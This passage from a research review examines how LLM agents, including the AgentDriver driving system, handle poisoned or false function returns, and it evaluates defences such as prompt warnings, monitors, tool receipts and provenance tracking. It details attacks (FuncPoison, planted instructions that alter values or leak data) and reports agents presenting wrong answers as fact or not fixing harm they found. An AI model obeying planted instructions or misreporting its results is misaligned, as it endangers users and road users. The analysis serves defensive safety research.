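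The misleading returns in this condition were paragraphs from other pages related to the same question, which could be true and still not contain the answer. The fall to 2.8 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o believed falsehoods 97 per cent of the time. It used an average of 7.81 of the eight steps allowed, so in many runs it was probably still searching when it ran out of steps. In claim checking, the agent scored 11.0 per cent. Random guessing among two or three verdicts would score at least a third, so the agent was often doing something other than choosing the wrong verdict.

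The agents still failed to use evidence they had. GPT-4o answered about half the questions from memory when it received no returns, but hardly ever gave a correct answer when it received irrelevant ones, although it had the same memory available. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B expressed more uncertainty in its first step in runs that later failed. Like the Qwen3 models that mentioned a conflict, the agent did not reliably act on the doubt it expressed.

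The calculator test is closer to a poisoned detector, because the function returned specific false values. It shifted whole-number results by about 10 per cent and gave the same wrong result whenever the agent repeated a calculation. Qwen2.5-7B solved 52 per cent of the problems when it received no results and 14 per cent when it received wrong ones.

Agents could recover if later searches worked normally. When only the first search led to a wrong page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, much closer to its score when every search worked normally (44.8) than to its score when none did (22.3). Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o withstood a single misleading result at the start better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but its performance collapsed when the misleading results continued.

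A car takes many new readings as it approaches a pedestrian, so an agent that accepts one false return may recover if a later reading is correct. A detector that always returns "None" never reveals the pedestrian, and one that gives a false return only at the critical moment may leave the agent too little time to act on a later correct reading.

### Faulty data without an attacker

In November 2026, Kaynar and colleagues, whose simulated faults appeared in the previous section, reported on 2,100 runs in which they had set a function to fail. Depending on the model, between 19 and 68 per cent of runs still ended with the right answer, while between 6 and 26 per cent ended with a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact. In the rest, the agent either admitted that it couldn't get the data or gave no result.

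DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate of confident wrong answers, 5.5 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B the highest, 25.9 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 62.9 per cent of runs, almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (67.6 per cent), but gave confident wrong answers in 19.0 per cent, so an agent that is good at working around a fault evidently isn't always cautious when the workaround fails.

Incomplete data that looked normal was the most dangerous fault for every model. It led even DeepSeek-V4 to give confident wrong answers in 27.2 per cent of runs. The rates for this fault probably understate the risk, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

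The agents' retries help show whether they noticed a fault. When a call visibly and persistently failed, agents that repeated it three or more times gave confident wrong answers in 7.0 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that repeated it once or not at all. When a function returned incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 per cent of runs, which fits what Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion. This doesn't show that calling again would have helped, since these faults persisted and too few agents tried.

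When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning before each action, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent across all faults and from 38 to 52 per cent with incomplete data, while the success rate stayed almost the same. Half a table can contain clues that the rest is missing, such as a total that looks too small or a list that stops early, and an agent that reasons first has a chance to notice them. A detector's "None" contains no comparable clue, so reasoning first might help much less in a car.

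### False facts and planted instructions

Some models that rarely obey an attacker's planted instructions still often accept false search results. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, but Opus adopted about half of the plausible false search answers and Sonnet nearly 60 per cent.

The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests measured different things. Shaikh and Montaruli mostly tried to make agents leak data, which companies train their models to refuse. Yang and colleagues asked ordinary questions and gave the agents no reason to suspect an attack. An agent can also reject a planted instruction because the user never asked for the action, but a false answer to the user's question looks like what the agent was asked to find.

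Obedience to planted instructions also varies greatly between tests. Such instructions succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 12.6 per cent of runs in *INFUSE* (2026), a general test of agents, but in 58.1 per cent in a set of largely legal tasks from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026). The second figure is higher than the rate at which GPT-5.4 adopted false search answers (52.0 per cent). Models therefore do not consistently resist planted instructions while accepting false facts.

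*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) compared two kinds of planted instruction in one experiment, in which models produced industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets and inspection reports, from source documents. A Claude Sonnet model never followed planted instructions to disregard its original ones, but it followed planted instructions to change true information to false in 45 per cent of trials. GPT-4o followed the first kind in 30 per cent of trials and the second in 100 per cent.

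Even here, the planted text told the model to alter a value rather than giving it false information as a plain return. The 45 per cent therefore still measures obedience to an instruction, although one that looks like a routine correction. In half the trials, Watson and colleagues added the text to the end of the user's prompt instead of hiding it in a document. Most users would want a model to accept a correction that appears to come from them.

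## What happened when driving agents were given a poisoned library

Long and Li tested their attack on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Each drive lasts 20 seconds and includes data from cameras, radars and a laser scanner. At a given moment in a recording, the agents plan the car's path for the next three seconds, and the test compares their plan with the path the human driver took. Long and Li set aside about 6,000 such moments, which they call scenes. A single drive supplies about 40 of them, so neighbouring scenes often show almost the same stretch of road.

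The researchers' AgentDriver runs on fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. They also rebuilt AgentThink as a chain of agents. This version has no earlier results to compare with, because the original paper, *AgentThink*, scores the model on its answers to questions about driving, not on planned paths.

### How the tests score a planned path

The L2 distance, or deviation, is the straight-line distance between where the plan puts the car and where the human driver was at the same time. If (*x̂*ₜ, *ŷ*ₜ) is the planned position after *t* seconds and (*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the human driver's position:

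*L2*ₜ = √[(*x̂*ₜ − *x*ₜ)² + (*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ)²]

The collision rate is the share of planned paths that run into another object:

collision rate = paths that collide / all paths

The attack success rate combines the two. A scene counts as a success for the attacker if the path collides or if its largest deviation exceeds a threshold δ:

*success*ᵢ = 1 if maxₜ *L2*ₜ > δ or path *i* collides, and 0 otherwise

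attack success rate = (sum of *success*ᵢ over all scenes) / (number of scenes)

The table shows how three invented plans would score if none of them registered as a collision.

| Plan | Deviation after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | Mean | Success at 3 m | Success at 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on where the human stopped for a pedestrian | 1, 4, 9 m | 4.7 m | Yes | Yes |
| Stops on an empty road | 2, 6, 11 m | 6.3 m | Yes | Yes |
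| Drifts towards the oncoming lane | 0.5, 1.2, 2 m | 1.2 m | No | No |

The attack success rate for these three scenes is 67 per cent at either threshold. The needless stop has a larger deviation than the plan that drives at the pedestrian, and the drift counts only if the car hits something.

### Results on the two systems

| System | Mean deviation | Collision rate | Success at 3 m | Success at 6 m |
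|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDriver, no attack | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentDriver, AgentPoison | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |
| AgentDriver, FuncPoison | 10.52 m | 4.58% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| AgentThink, no attack | 1.57 m | 0.31% | 16.3% | 2.4% |
| AgentThink, FuncPoison | 9.86 m | 3.57% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

The attack success rate of 15.5 per cent with no attack counts AgentDriver's ordinary errors, which are scenes where the unpoisoned system strayed more than 3 metres from the human driver's path or hit something. The attack therefore accounts for at least 70.8 percentage points of the 86.3 per cent. It made AgentDriver fail at least five in six of the scenes it would otherwise have passed.

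Ordinary errors matter much less at a threshold of 6 metres, where the baseline is 2.5 per cent and the attack still succeeds in 82.3 per cent of scenes. The attack's success rate against AgentDriver stayed above 80 per cent up to a threshold of about 8 metres, so most of the deviations were evidently large.

The reported rates amount to about 15 collisions in 6,000 scenes without the attack and 275 with it, an 18-fold increase. But at least 94 per cent of the attack's successes at 3 metres involved no collision.

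Long and Li also ran five earlier attacks on AgentDriver. The strongest was AgentPoison, which plants false material in an agent's memory or in what its tools return. Its success rate came within six percentage points of FuncPoison's at 3 metres but was more than 30 points lower at 6 metres. The other four, which target prompts, training data or reasoning steps, succeeded in 18.5 to 56.8 per cent of scenes at 3 metres. These attacks require different kinds of access, so the ranking doesn't show which is the greatest practical threat. Long and Li give no AgentPoison result for AgentThink.

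### What a deviation of ten metres can mean

Researchers calculate the mean deviation in at least two ways. The method used for the driving system UniAD averages the deviations at 1, 2 and 3 seconds into the path. The method used for another system, ST-P3, first averages the deviations at all positions up to each of those times. This gives more weight to early positions, when even a bad path has had little time to deviate. Mao and colleagues report a mean deviation for the original AgentDriver of 0.74 metres by the UniAD method and 0.37 metres by the ST-P3 method. Long and Li don't say which method they used. Their unpoisoned version has a mean deviation of 1.46 metres, which is worse than either figure but close to the original's deviation at 3 seconds (1.34 metres).

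The choice of method also affects which collisions are counted. The UniAD method counts only collisions with vehicles, while the ST-P3 method also includes pedestrians. Under the UniAD method, a plan that ran over a pedestrian would not count as a collision, though it might still count as a successful attack because the human driver had stopped.

FuncPoison's mean deviation of 10.52 metres may be close to what a car would score by barely moving. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a false speed of zero to VAD, a planner that uses camera images. VAD then planned almost no movement, and its mean deviation rose to 6.16 metres. Their figures appear to follow the ST-P3 method, and the same paths would score roughly 10 metres by the UniAD method.

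VAD's nearly stationary paths also had a mean collision rate of 7.98 per cent, higher than the poisoned AgentDriver's, probably because other vehicles in a recording follow their recorded paths and can't brake for a stopped car. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether the poisoned AgentDriver stopped for no reason or drove into danger. Both can cause accidents, but a needless stop is a different failure from missing a pedestrian.

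### Planning without seeing the road

A planner can score well on nuScenes without camera or laser data. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on only the car's own recent movement and a command such as "turn left". Its mean deviation was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 0.19 per cent against 0.14, a difference of two or three scenes in 4,819.

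One reason is that the car drives straight in 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data, by Li and colleagues' count. When they gave VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its mean deviation rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Mao and colleagues ran a similar check on AgentDriver. A version that knew only the car's own state had a mean deviation of 0.93 metres and a collision rate of 0.32 per cent. The full system, trained on the same amount of data, scored 0.80 metres and 0.23 per cent.

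These results make it unlikely that missing obstacles caused most of FuncPoison's effect. If AgentDriver strays by only about a metre without any information about the road, a detector that returned "None" in every scene should not, on average, push it ten metres off course. The comparison is imperfect because Mao and colleagues trained that version to work without road information, whereas a poisoned system has learned to depend on it. Still, the poisoned functions probably returned something more disruptive than an empty road. Long and Li don't report what the functions returned in each scene, or how often the agents wrongly concluded that no obstacle was present.

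The same results also show why a small average deviation would be weak evidence of safety. A plan that fails to stop for a pedestrian may stay within a few metres of the human driver's path and still kill someone. If such scenes are rare in the recordings, they will hardly affect the average.

Collision rates can also mislead, because the usual way of checking for collisions produces false alarms. Researchers divide the road into a grid and mark the squares that contain objects. With half-metre squares, Zhai and colleagues found that this method counted about 2 per cent of the human drivers' own paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything. With slightly larger squares, it counted 3 per cent. Both figures are many times AgentDriver's baseline of 0.25 per cent, so a reported collision rate depends heavily on how researchers handle false alarms. Long and Li give only the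 general formula for the rate and don't explain how they handled them.

Li and colleagues measured how often planned paths hit the road's edge, which deviation and collisions with other road users don't directly capture. They applied this measure to UniAD, which adjusts its planned paths to avoid objects. The adjustment cut the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent but raised the rate of hitting the road's edge from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. The original AgentDriver corrects its paths in much the same way, so its corrections might also lower the collision rate while making more paths hit the road's edge.

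### From one return to the final plan

In Long and Li's AgentDriver, the memory, reasoning and planning agents depend on the perception agent's report for what is on the road. They can't call the detector again or consult the map, so they treat the report as fact. The false return can therefore reach the plan even if none of them makes a mistake of its own.

A false return in AgentThink can also affect what the system looks for next. If an early detector returns "None", a later thinking agent has little reason to check where a pedestrian is heading.

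Repetition may make the false claim look better supported than it is. Suppose the perception report, the memory agent's summary and the reasoning agent's conclusion all tell the planner that the road is clear. All three statements come from one detector, so together they provide no more evidence than one. A planner that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

The invented numbers used earlier for the detector and the second sensor show how much this could matter. There, a return of "clear" multiplied the odds of an obstacle by about 0.0314, from a starting value of 0.25:

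Counted once: 0.25 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.0078

Counted three times: 0.25 × 0.0314³ ≈ 0.0000077

An alarm from the second sensor multiplied the odds by nine, which was enough to make the agent brake when it counted the detector's return once. If it counted the return three times, the alarm would raise the odds to only about 0.00007, far below the 0.01 at which braking becomes worthwhile, and the car would wrongly drive on. Long and Li did not test whether their planner makes this mistake.

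False information could also persist beyond the scene it came from. Mao and colleagues designed AgentDriver's memory of past drives so that people can add to it while the system is in use. They intended the additions to be demonstrations by human drivers, but a developer who stored the system's own drives there might preserve the effects of a false return. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* describes a stricter long-term memory. It can't change during a drive, and new experiences enter it later only if the final answer was correct, the function calls were valid, and the reasoning agreed with what the functions returned. A false return could pass the last two checks. The first would catch it if it had led to a wrong answer and someone knew the right one.

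### The direct route and the longer ones

Long and Li compared three routes through AgentDriver, using the same poisoned descriptions each time. The false perception result reached the planning agent directly, through the memory agent, or through both the memory and reasoning agents. The direct route had the highest attack success rate at low thresholds, but its rate dropped sharply beyond 10 metres. The two longer routes still succeeded in about 30 to 40 per cent of scenes at thresholds beyond 20 metres.

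If a car travels in the same direction as the human driver but ends up 20 metres away within three seconds, its average speed must differ from the human's by at least 24 kilometres an hour. It might be standing still while the human drives on, or going much too fast. Either would be a serious planning failure, not a small misjudgement that grew a little at each stage.

Long and Li hypothesise that the intermediate agents reinterpret the false information and reinforce it. This is possible, but they don't report what those agents wrote. Alternatively, a false report may have led to a bad match in AgentDriver's memory, so that the planner copied a path suited to a different road. Longer routes also give the agents more chances to make ordinary errors. Sending true reports along each route would show how much of the deviation comes from the route itself, but Long and Li give no such results.

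They conclude that indirect routes can be more effective than direct ones, especially when the test allows large deviations. For a real car, the lower thresholds arguably matter more, because a deviation of five metres is enough to put it on the pavement or into oncoming traffic. The direct route was more effective at that threshold. The results therefore support the claim that false information survives being passed through several agents, but not the broader claim that each agent amplifies it.

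### False perception without a poisoned library

FuncPoison changes both which function the agent calls and what that function returns. In the selection experiment, AgentDriver called the poisoned function in 98 per cent of cases, so few of the attack's failures can be due to the agent not calling it. But Long and Li never ran a test that kept the agent's choice of function fixed and changed only what the function returned, which would show how much harm false data does by itself.

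An earlier study, *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024), counted an attack as successful if it led to a crash or a traffic violation, which is closer to actual harm than a deviation from a human driver's path. The team, which is not the one that tested the MCP catalogues, altered the perception data given to AgentDriver and three other driving agents in scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The agents had no poisoned function to choose. Some attacks hid real objects, invented false ones or changed objects' labels, while others shifted an object's tracked position.

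Attacks on object detection succeeded against AgentDriver in 33 of 46 scenarios (71.7 per cent), and attacks on tracking in 15 of 20. With so few scenarios, the true success rate for object detection attacks could plausibly be from 57 to 83 per cent. The 71.7 per cent figure also combines attacks that hid objects with attacks that invented or mislabelled them, so it doesn't measure how often hiding a pedestrian would succeed. Even so, the study is good evidence that false perception data alone can make AgentDriver drive dangerously.

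In one scenario, the attack made a stop sign appear as a 100 kilometre-an-hour speed limit while the car was travelling at 43. AgentDriver kept its speed, partly because its memory contained similar drives in which keeping speed had been safe. Those memories were accurate, but they came from normal driving and gave the agent no reason to doubt the sign.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-Driver, an earlier planner without such a memory, did worse than AgentDriver on tracking, where 80 per cent of attacks succeeded. It resisted detection attacks better, with 30.4 per cent succeeding. In the stop sign scenario, it identified the change from a stop sign to a speed limit sign but still did not brake. It failed to act on the evidence it had, like the agents that accepted a wrong calculation after detecting a conflict.

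### Why agents in teams check less

Dividing a task among several agents can also reduce how much they check. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They had to balance the cost of treatment against the danger of missing a case. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

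The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. Claude Mythos Preview's teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Using a more capable model therefore did not consistently make teams safer or less safe.

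Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. The programmers mostly kept to their own parts of the work. In the Mythos Preview runs, compared with single agents, teams tested the complete program less often, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found.

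A regression, which estimates how much of a difference remains after accounting for other factors, supports this explanation. Single agents had a 24.1-point advantage overall. It fell to 18.4 points after accounting for whether any agent tested the complete program, to 16.8 after adding whether any agent discovered harm, and to 3.9 after adding attempts to fix the harm. Less testing explains part of the gap, but the failure to act on a discovery seems to have mattered more.

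This evidence is only suggestive. A Claude model labelled the behaviours from transcripts after receiving each run's final score. Knowing the score could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. The order in which the researchers added the behaviours also affects how much each appears to explain. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

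Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement also had the manager write a safety specification.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents working as programmers and consultants, and planted no false data. The later agents in AgentDriver can't check the detector, so a lack of responsibility can't be what stops them from checking it. The finding would matter more for a driving team in which several agents could consult a camera or a map, and each assumed that another had done so. A safety lead might then get an agent to look, but the lead would need its own source of information about the road to discover a false "None".

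### Recorded roads, simulators and newer models

Because the scenes are recorded, the car never follows the plan that the test scores. This could make FuncPoison look more harmful than it would be on a road, where another driver might brake or the system might correct itself when a later reading reveals the obstacle. It could also make the attack look less harmful, because each scene starts from the human driver's safe position and a mistake has only three seconds to develop.

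A closed-loop test, in which a simulated car follows its own plans and the traffic responds, would capture both effects. Mao and colleagues ran an unpoisoned AgentDriver this way on ten CARLA routes. It completed 91.4 per cent of the distance, but its driving score, which deducts points for collisions, running red lights and other violations, was 57.3 out of 100. A closed-loop test of a poisoned library would therefore also need runs on the same routes with an unpoisoned one, to separate the attack's effects from AgentDriver's frequent ordinary errors.

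A newer model than GPT-3.5 might be harder to steer towards a poisoned function. But once it called the function, it would receive the same false text, and better reasoning wouldn't reveal a pedestrian that the text left out.

A model that can see the road is in a better position. The one in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* receives images from six cameras and a scene summary from a separate perception network, so a false "None" could conflict with both. The paper reports tests with degraded images but not with false function returns. The images might not be enough, since the agents in *AGENTABSTAIN* often continued a task after receiving conflicting evidence.

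## How returns can be checked before the agent acts

A detector's false "None" is identical to a true one, so an agent needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as its own knowledge, an earlier reading or another sensor. Several of the checks researchers have tested change how the agent treats a return without supplying such evidence. These checks can help an agent that already has a reason to doubt the return.

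### Warnings in the prompt

Long and Li tried eight defences on AgentDriver, six from research on prompt injection and two from research on teams of agents. All eight alter text that the agents read. The table gives the attack success rate at a threshold of 3 metres when the false result goes straight from the perception agent to the planning agent.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
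|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 86.3% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords prompts to avoid trigger phrases | 86.3% |
| Sandwich prevention | Puts trusted instructions around the user's input | 86.0% |
| Delimiters | Marks off the parts of a prompt | 85.8% |
| Memory vaccines | Adds safe entries to the memory in advance | 85.2% |
| Boundary awareness | Marks which text came from a function | 84.3% |
| Explicit reminder | Gives examples that warn of injection | 81.0% |
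| Safety instruction | Adds safety rules to the agents' prompts | 79.0% |
| Instructional prevention | Uses instructions to restrict the model's behaviour | 78.7% |

Three defences in Long and Li's table did better than boundary awareness, which they call the strongest. The best of them, instructional prevention, removed only 7.6 of the 70.8 or more percentage points that the attack added. Differences of a point or less mean little here, because neighbouring scenes in the test data are very similar.

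Long and Li combined boundary awareness with the safety instruction to defend against false results that had first passed through the memory and reasoning agents. The attack still succeeded in more than half the scenes at thresholds up to 15 metres, and the combination did little better than either defence alone.

The better defences may have made the agents doubt the false return, or made the perception agent less likely to call the poisoned function. The second seems more likely, because these defences are warnings about planted instructions, and the poisoned description contained one.

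Marking text as a function's output shows the model where the text came from. Every return from the pedestrian detector gets the same mark, whether it is true or false, so the mark can't help the model tell which returns are false. An agent that ignored the detector because of the mark would lose the true returns too. A mark could help the model judge whether a return is true only if whoever attached it knew something about the road that the function had not reported.

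### Prompts, labels and training against false returns

Yang and colleagues tested remedies on agents that could answer many of the questions without a function, and so often did have evidence against a false return. The researchers added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models: check returns against the agent's own knowledge and the terms of the task ("compare"), investigate conflicting returns with more calls ("verify"), or report conflicts and explain the answer ("disclose"). In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of plausible false returns that agents adopted, and the second is their accuracy when the returns were correct.

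| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

The compare instruction did most to reduce adoption in search, but it also made agents reject some correct results. Per 100 false returns it prevented 7.8 adoptions, and per 100 correct ones it cost 3.3 right answers. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the instruction is worth using only when the share of false returns exceeds:

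3.3 / (3.3 + 7.8) ≈ 0.30

Few search tools are wrong that often, so the instruction could be a poor choice for a search assistant. It could be a good choice where errors are dangerous, because the break-even share drops to about 0.4 per cent if adopting a falsehood is 100 times as bad as losing a right answer.

The verify instruction barely reduced accuracy. Its success is slightly surprising, because calling the same function again couldn't return a correct result. Yang and colleagues altered the search results, and the code executor applied the same wrong factor every time. Perhaps the instruction made agents pay more attention to what they could work out themselves. It might help more when an agent can call a second source that hasn't been tampered with.

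Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to false search results and instructed the models to consider them. The label "Low" reduced adoption of the false results from 75.4 to 70.3 per cent, while with "High" it was 74.9 per cent. Naming a source made little difference, with adoption at 72.2 per cent for Reuters and 71.1 per cent for X. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, adopted fewer false results even when the label was "High", so it may have been responding to the instruction more than to the label. The researchers labelled only false results, so it is unknown how labels would affect the adoption of correct ones. A label is also useful only if whoever supplies it knows how reliable the function is, and the operator of a poisoned function has no reason to label it honestly.

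Further training on search questions achieved less. When Yang and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B on successful examples, including some in which the agent resisted a false result, its adoption rate rose from 67.2 to 71.6 per cent and its accuracy with correct results fell from 95.5 to 91.9. Training on pairs of responses, with the resistant one marked as better, lowered adoption in all three models tested. The largest drop was 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, which also lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Rewarding correct answers largely preserved accuracy but increased adoption in two of the three models. These were small training runs, so a larger effort might do better, but training a model to trust its memory more doesn't teach it when its memory is right.

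The last remedy acts on the model's hidden state, *h*. Yang and colleagues averaged the hidden states that followed false and correct returns from the code executor, then added the difference while the model wrote its answer:

*h* ← *h* + α(*h̄*_false − *h̄*_correct)

A positive α pushes the model towards the hidden state that a false return normally produces. At α = 0.25, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false results and gave more right answers, and it lost no accuracy when the returns were correct. The other two models also adopted fewer false results, but without a matching gain in accuracy. At the strongest setting, all three lost accuracy even with correct returns. The method only works if false and correct returns produce different hidden states, as they can in arithmetic. If both returns are "None" and the contexts are otherwise identical, the hidden states are the same, so there is no difference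 to add.

### Comparing the answer with the returns

Kaynar and colleagues check returns with a monitor outside the agent. The monitor raised the share of runs that ended correctly despite a fault from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent.

An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the agent had made up its answer. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. Kaynar and colleagues therefore moved most of the checking into ordinary code, which recalculates and matches figures. If the answer contains no figure to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it. A language model then judges only whether the agent has answered the question. After a veto, the agent gets advice and one chance to revise, so a mistaken veto does not necessarily ruin a good answer.

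The two Llama models improved most. Llama-3.1-70B went from 33 to 55 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-8B from 19 to 39. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer confident wrong answers (down 6.9 points) but also fewer correct ones (down 5.7). The monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, and advised them during the task as well as at the end. Some of the improvement may therefore come from good advice rather than better checking.

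A simpler remedy, instructing the agent to report missing data and never invent a value, also did little about incomplete data that looked normal. It lowered confident wrong answers from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall, but with incomplete data the rate rose from 38 to 40 per cent. An agent can't report missing data it hasn't noticed. The monitor would also miss the problem in the driving case, because "no object ahead" matches the detector's "None".

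*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to make the record of a function's output harder to falsify. The program that runs the functions signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model never sees. The receipt includes the function's name, fingerprints of its input and output, and the number of results. A checker then compares the agent's statements with the receipts in less than 15 milliseconds. In Basu's tests, it caught 94.2 per cent of references to calls that never happened and 91.3 per cent of false statements that a search had found nothing.

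These are errors by the agent. Basu explicitly excludes compromised functions, and warns that a malicious operator could supply false data that would be labelled "Fully Verified". Under this scheme, a statement that nothing is ahead passes if the receipt shows an empty result. Statements with the top label were correct 98.7 per cent of the time in the tests, but the errors tested were ones Basu had inserted into agents' responses, not the result of poisoned functions. A receipt would still be useful after a collision, as proof that the detector returned "None" and the model didn't invent it.

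When the program can't observe an agent's individual calls, Basu proposes checks that bring in new evidence, such as fetching a cited page again, rerunning a calculation or checking a share price against an independent source. These checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 3 to 7 metres.

### Earlier frames of the same scene

If a detector reported a pedestrian a moment ago and now returns "None", the agent has reason to doubt the new result, because pedestrians don't vanish. Song and colleagues, whose 2024 study of false perception data included AgentDriver, used this kind of evidence in a driving agent called Hudson.

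Hudson takes the list of tracked objects from the driving software, along with the car's speed, lane, location and weather. It turns several successive frames into text and prompts a language model to look for inconsistencies, such as a stop sign on a motorway, a pedestrian moving at 70 kilometres an hour or an object that suddenly disappears. If the model finds one, the prompt directs it to predict the objects' current positions from the earlier frames. In one simulated attack, a slower vehicle disappeared from the list while Hudson's car was approaching it on a motorway. GPT-4 inferred that the vehicle was probably still there and chose to change lanes.

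Song and colleagues ran 3,300 tests based on 33 attack set-ups. With GPT-4, Hudson detected an inconsistency in 83.3 per cent of tests and chose a safe action in 86.4 per cent. When the attack removed a vehicle, a stop sign or a pedestrian, Hudson detected the inconsistency and chose a safe action every time. Without Hudson's instructions, GPT-4 chose a safe action in only 48 of 330 tests and never identified a scene as inconsistent.

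Instructions made a very large difference here but very little in Long and Li's tests, most likely because Hudson's model had the evidence in front of it. Each test began with four accurate frames, which the model was instructed to use, followed by three false ones. When Song and colleagues supplied fewer accurate frames, Hudson did worse. In one case where a pedestrian had been removed, GPT-4 chose correctly with four accurate frames but wrongly with one.

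If a detector returned "None" from the start of the drive, Hudson would have no accurate frame to compare with. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker can't interfere before the perception system starts, and that the data reach Hudson over a secure channel. A poisoned function could violate both assumptions, so Hudson's perfect score on removed objects can't be assumed to apply to a poisoned library.

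Hudson also raised false alarms. GPT-4 flagged seven of 100 ordinary scenes as inconsistent, five of them on the grounds that having nothing near the car was unrealistic. The same reasoning would correctly flag a false "None", but it would also flag a road that really was empty. All 100 of GPT-4's driving decisions were safe, though ten were slower than necessary.

Speed was a more serious problem. GPT-4 took 11.8 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 164 metres. The smallest model, Gemma-1.1-7B, took 2.4 seconds, or 33 metres, and detected fewer attacks. Current models may well be faster, but such a check has to finish within the car's stopping distance to be useful.

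### A reading that doesn't pass through the library

The car can't use earlier frames to check for a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a parked van. It needs a second current reading, and how that reading reaches the planner matters as much as which sensor it comes from.

Take the invented figures used earlier, in which an honest detector misses 2 per cent of obstacles, a second sensor misses 10 per cent, and the chance of poisoning is 1 per cent. Suppose an attacker who has poisoned the library controls everything that passes through it. The chance that the planner hears only "clear" when an obstacle is present is then:

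Detector alone: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 3.0%

Second sensor through the same library: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 1.2%

Second sensor by a separate route: 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.3%

A second sensor read through the same library mostly guards against accidental errors. Adding more sensors to that library could never bring the figure below 1 per cent, because the attacker would control them all. Reading a sensor by a separate route removes that limit. If the attacker had altered only one function, the library's other readings would be intact, but the car's designers can't count on that.

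Conventional automated vehicles carry several kinds of sensor because each kind fails in different conditions. A camera works poorly in darkness and glare, while radar works in both but gives a much coarser picture. The cars that recorded the nuScenes drives had six cameras, five radars and a laser scanner. In the driving software that Song and colleagues worked with, a fusion component combines the camera and laser data and publishes a single list of tracked objects.

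This arrangement protects against a sensor that fails, but not against someone who alters the combined list afterwards. AgentDriver has the same weakness because its language model receives information from all of the car's sensors through one library. Having different sensors also doesn't guarantee independent errors. Song and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that hid objects from a camera and a laser scanner at once.

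Automatic emergency braking comes closer to what the calculation requires if it has its own sensor data and can brake regardless of the planner's output. Song and colleagues mention it as the safeguard that might still prevent a crash after an attack has misled the planner. Such a system doesn't have to interpret the scene or detect the poisoned function. It also avoids language models' tendency to carry on despite conflicting evidence, because the braking decision doesn't depend on the model.

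### Tracking where data came from

Other researchers have built agents that keep track of the origin of every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe one such system, FIDES, developed at Microsoft. It labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

Before a consequential action, such as sending an email, FIDES checks the labels and allows the call only if both the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. To keep one untrusted web page from blocking everything the agent tries to do afterwards, FIDES stores untrusted returns in variables, which the planning model can pass on without reading. If the agent needs something from a variable, a separate model with no access to functions reads the variable and answers in a restricted format.

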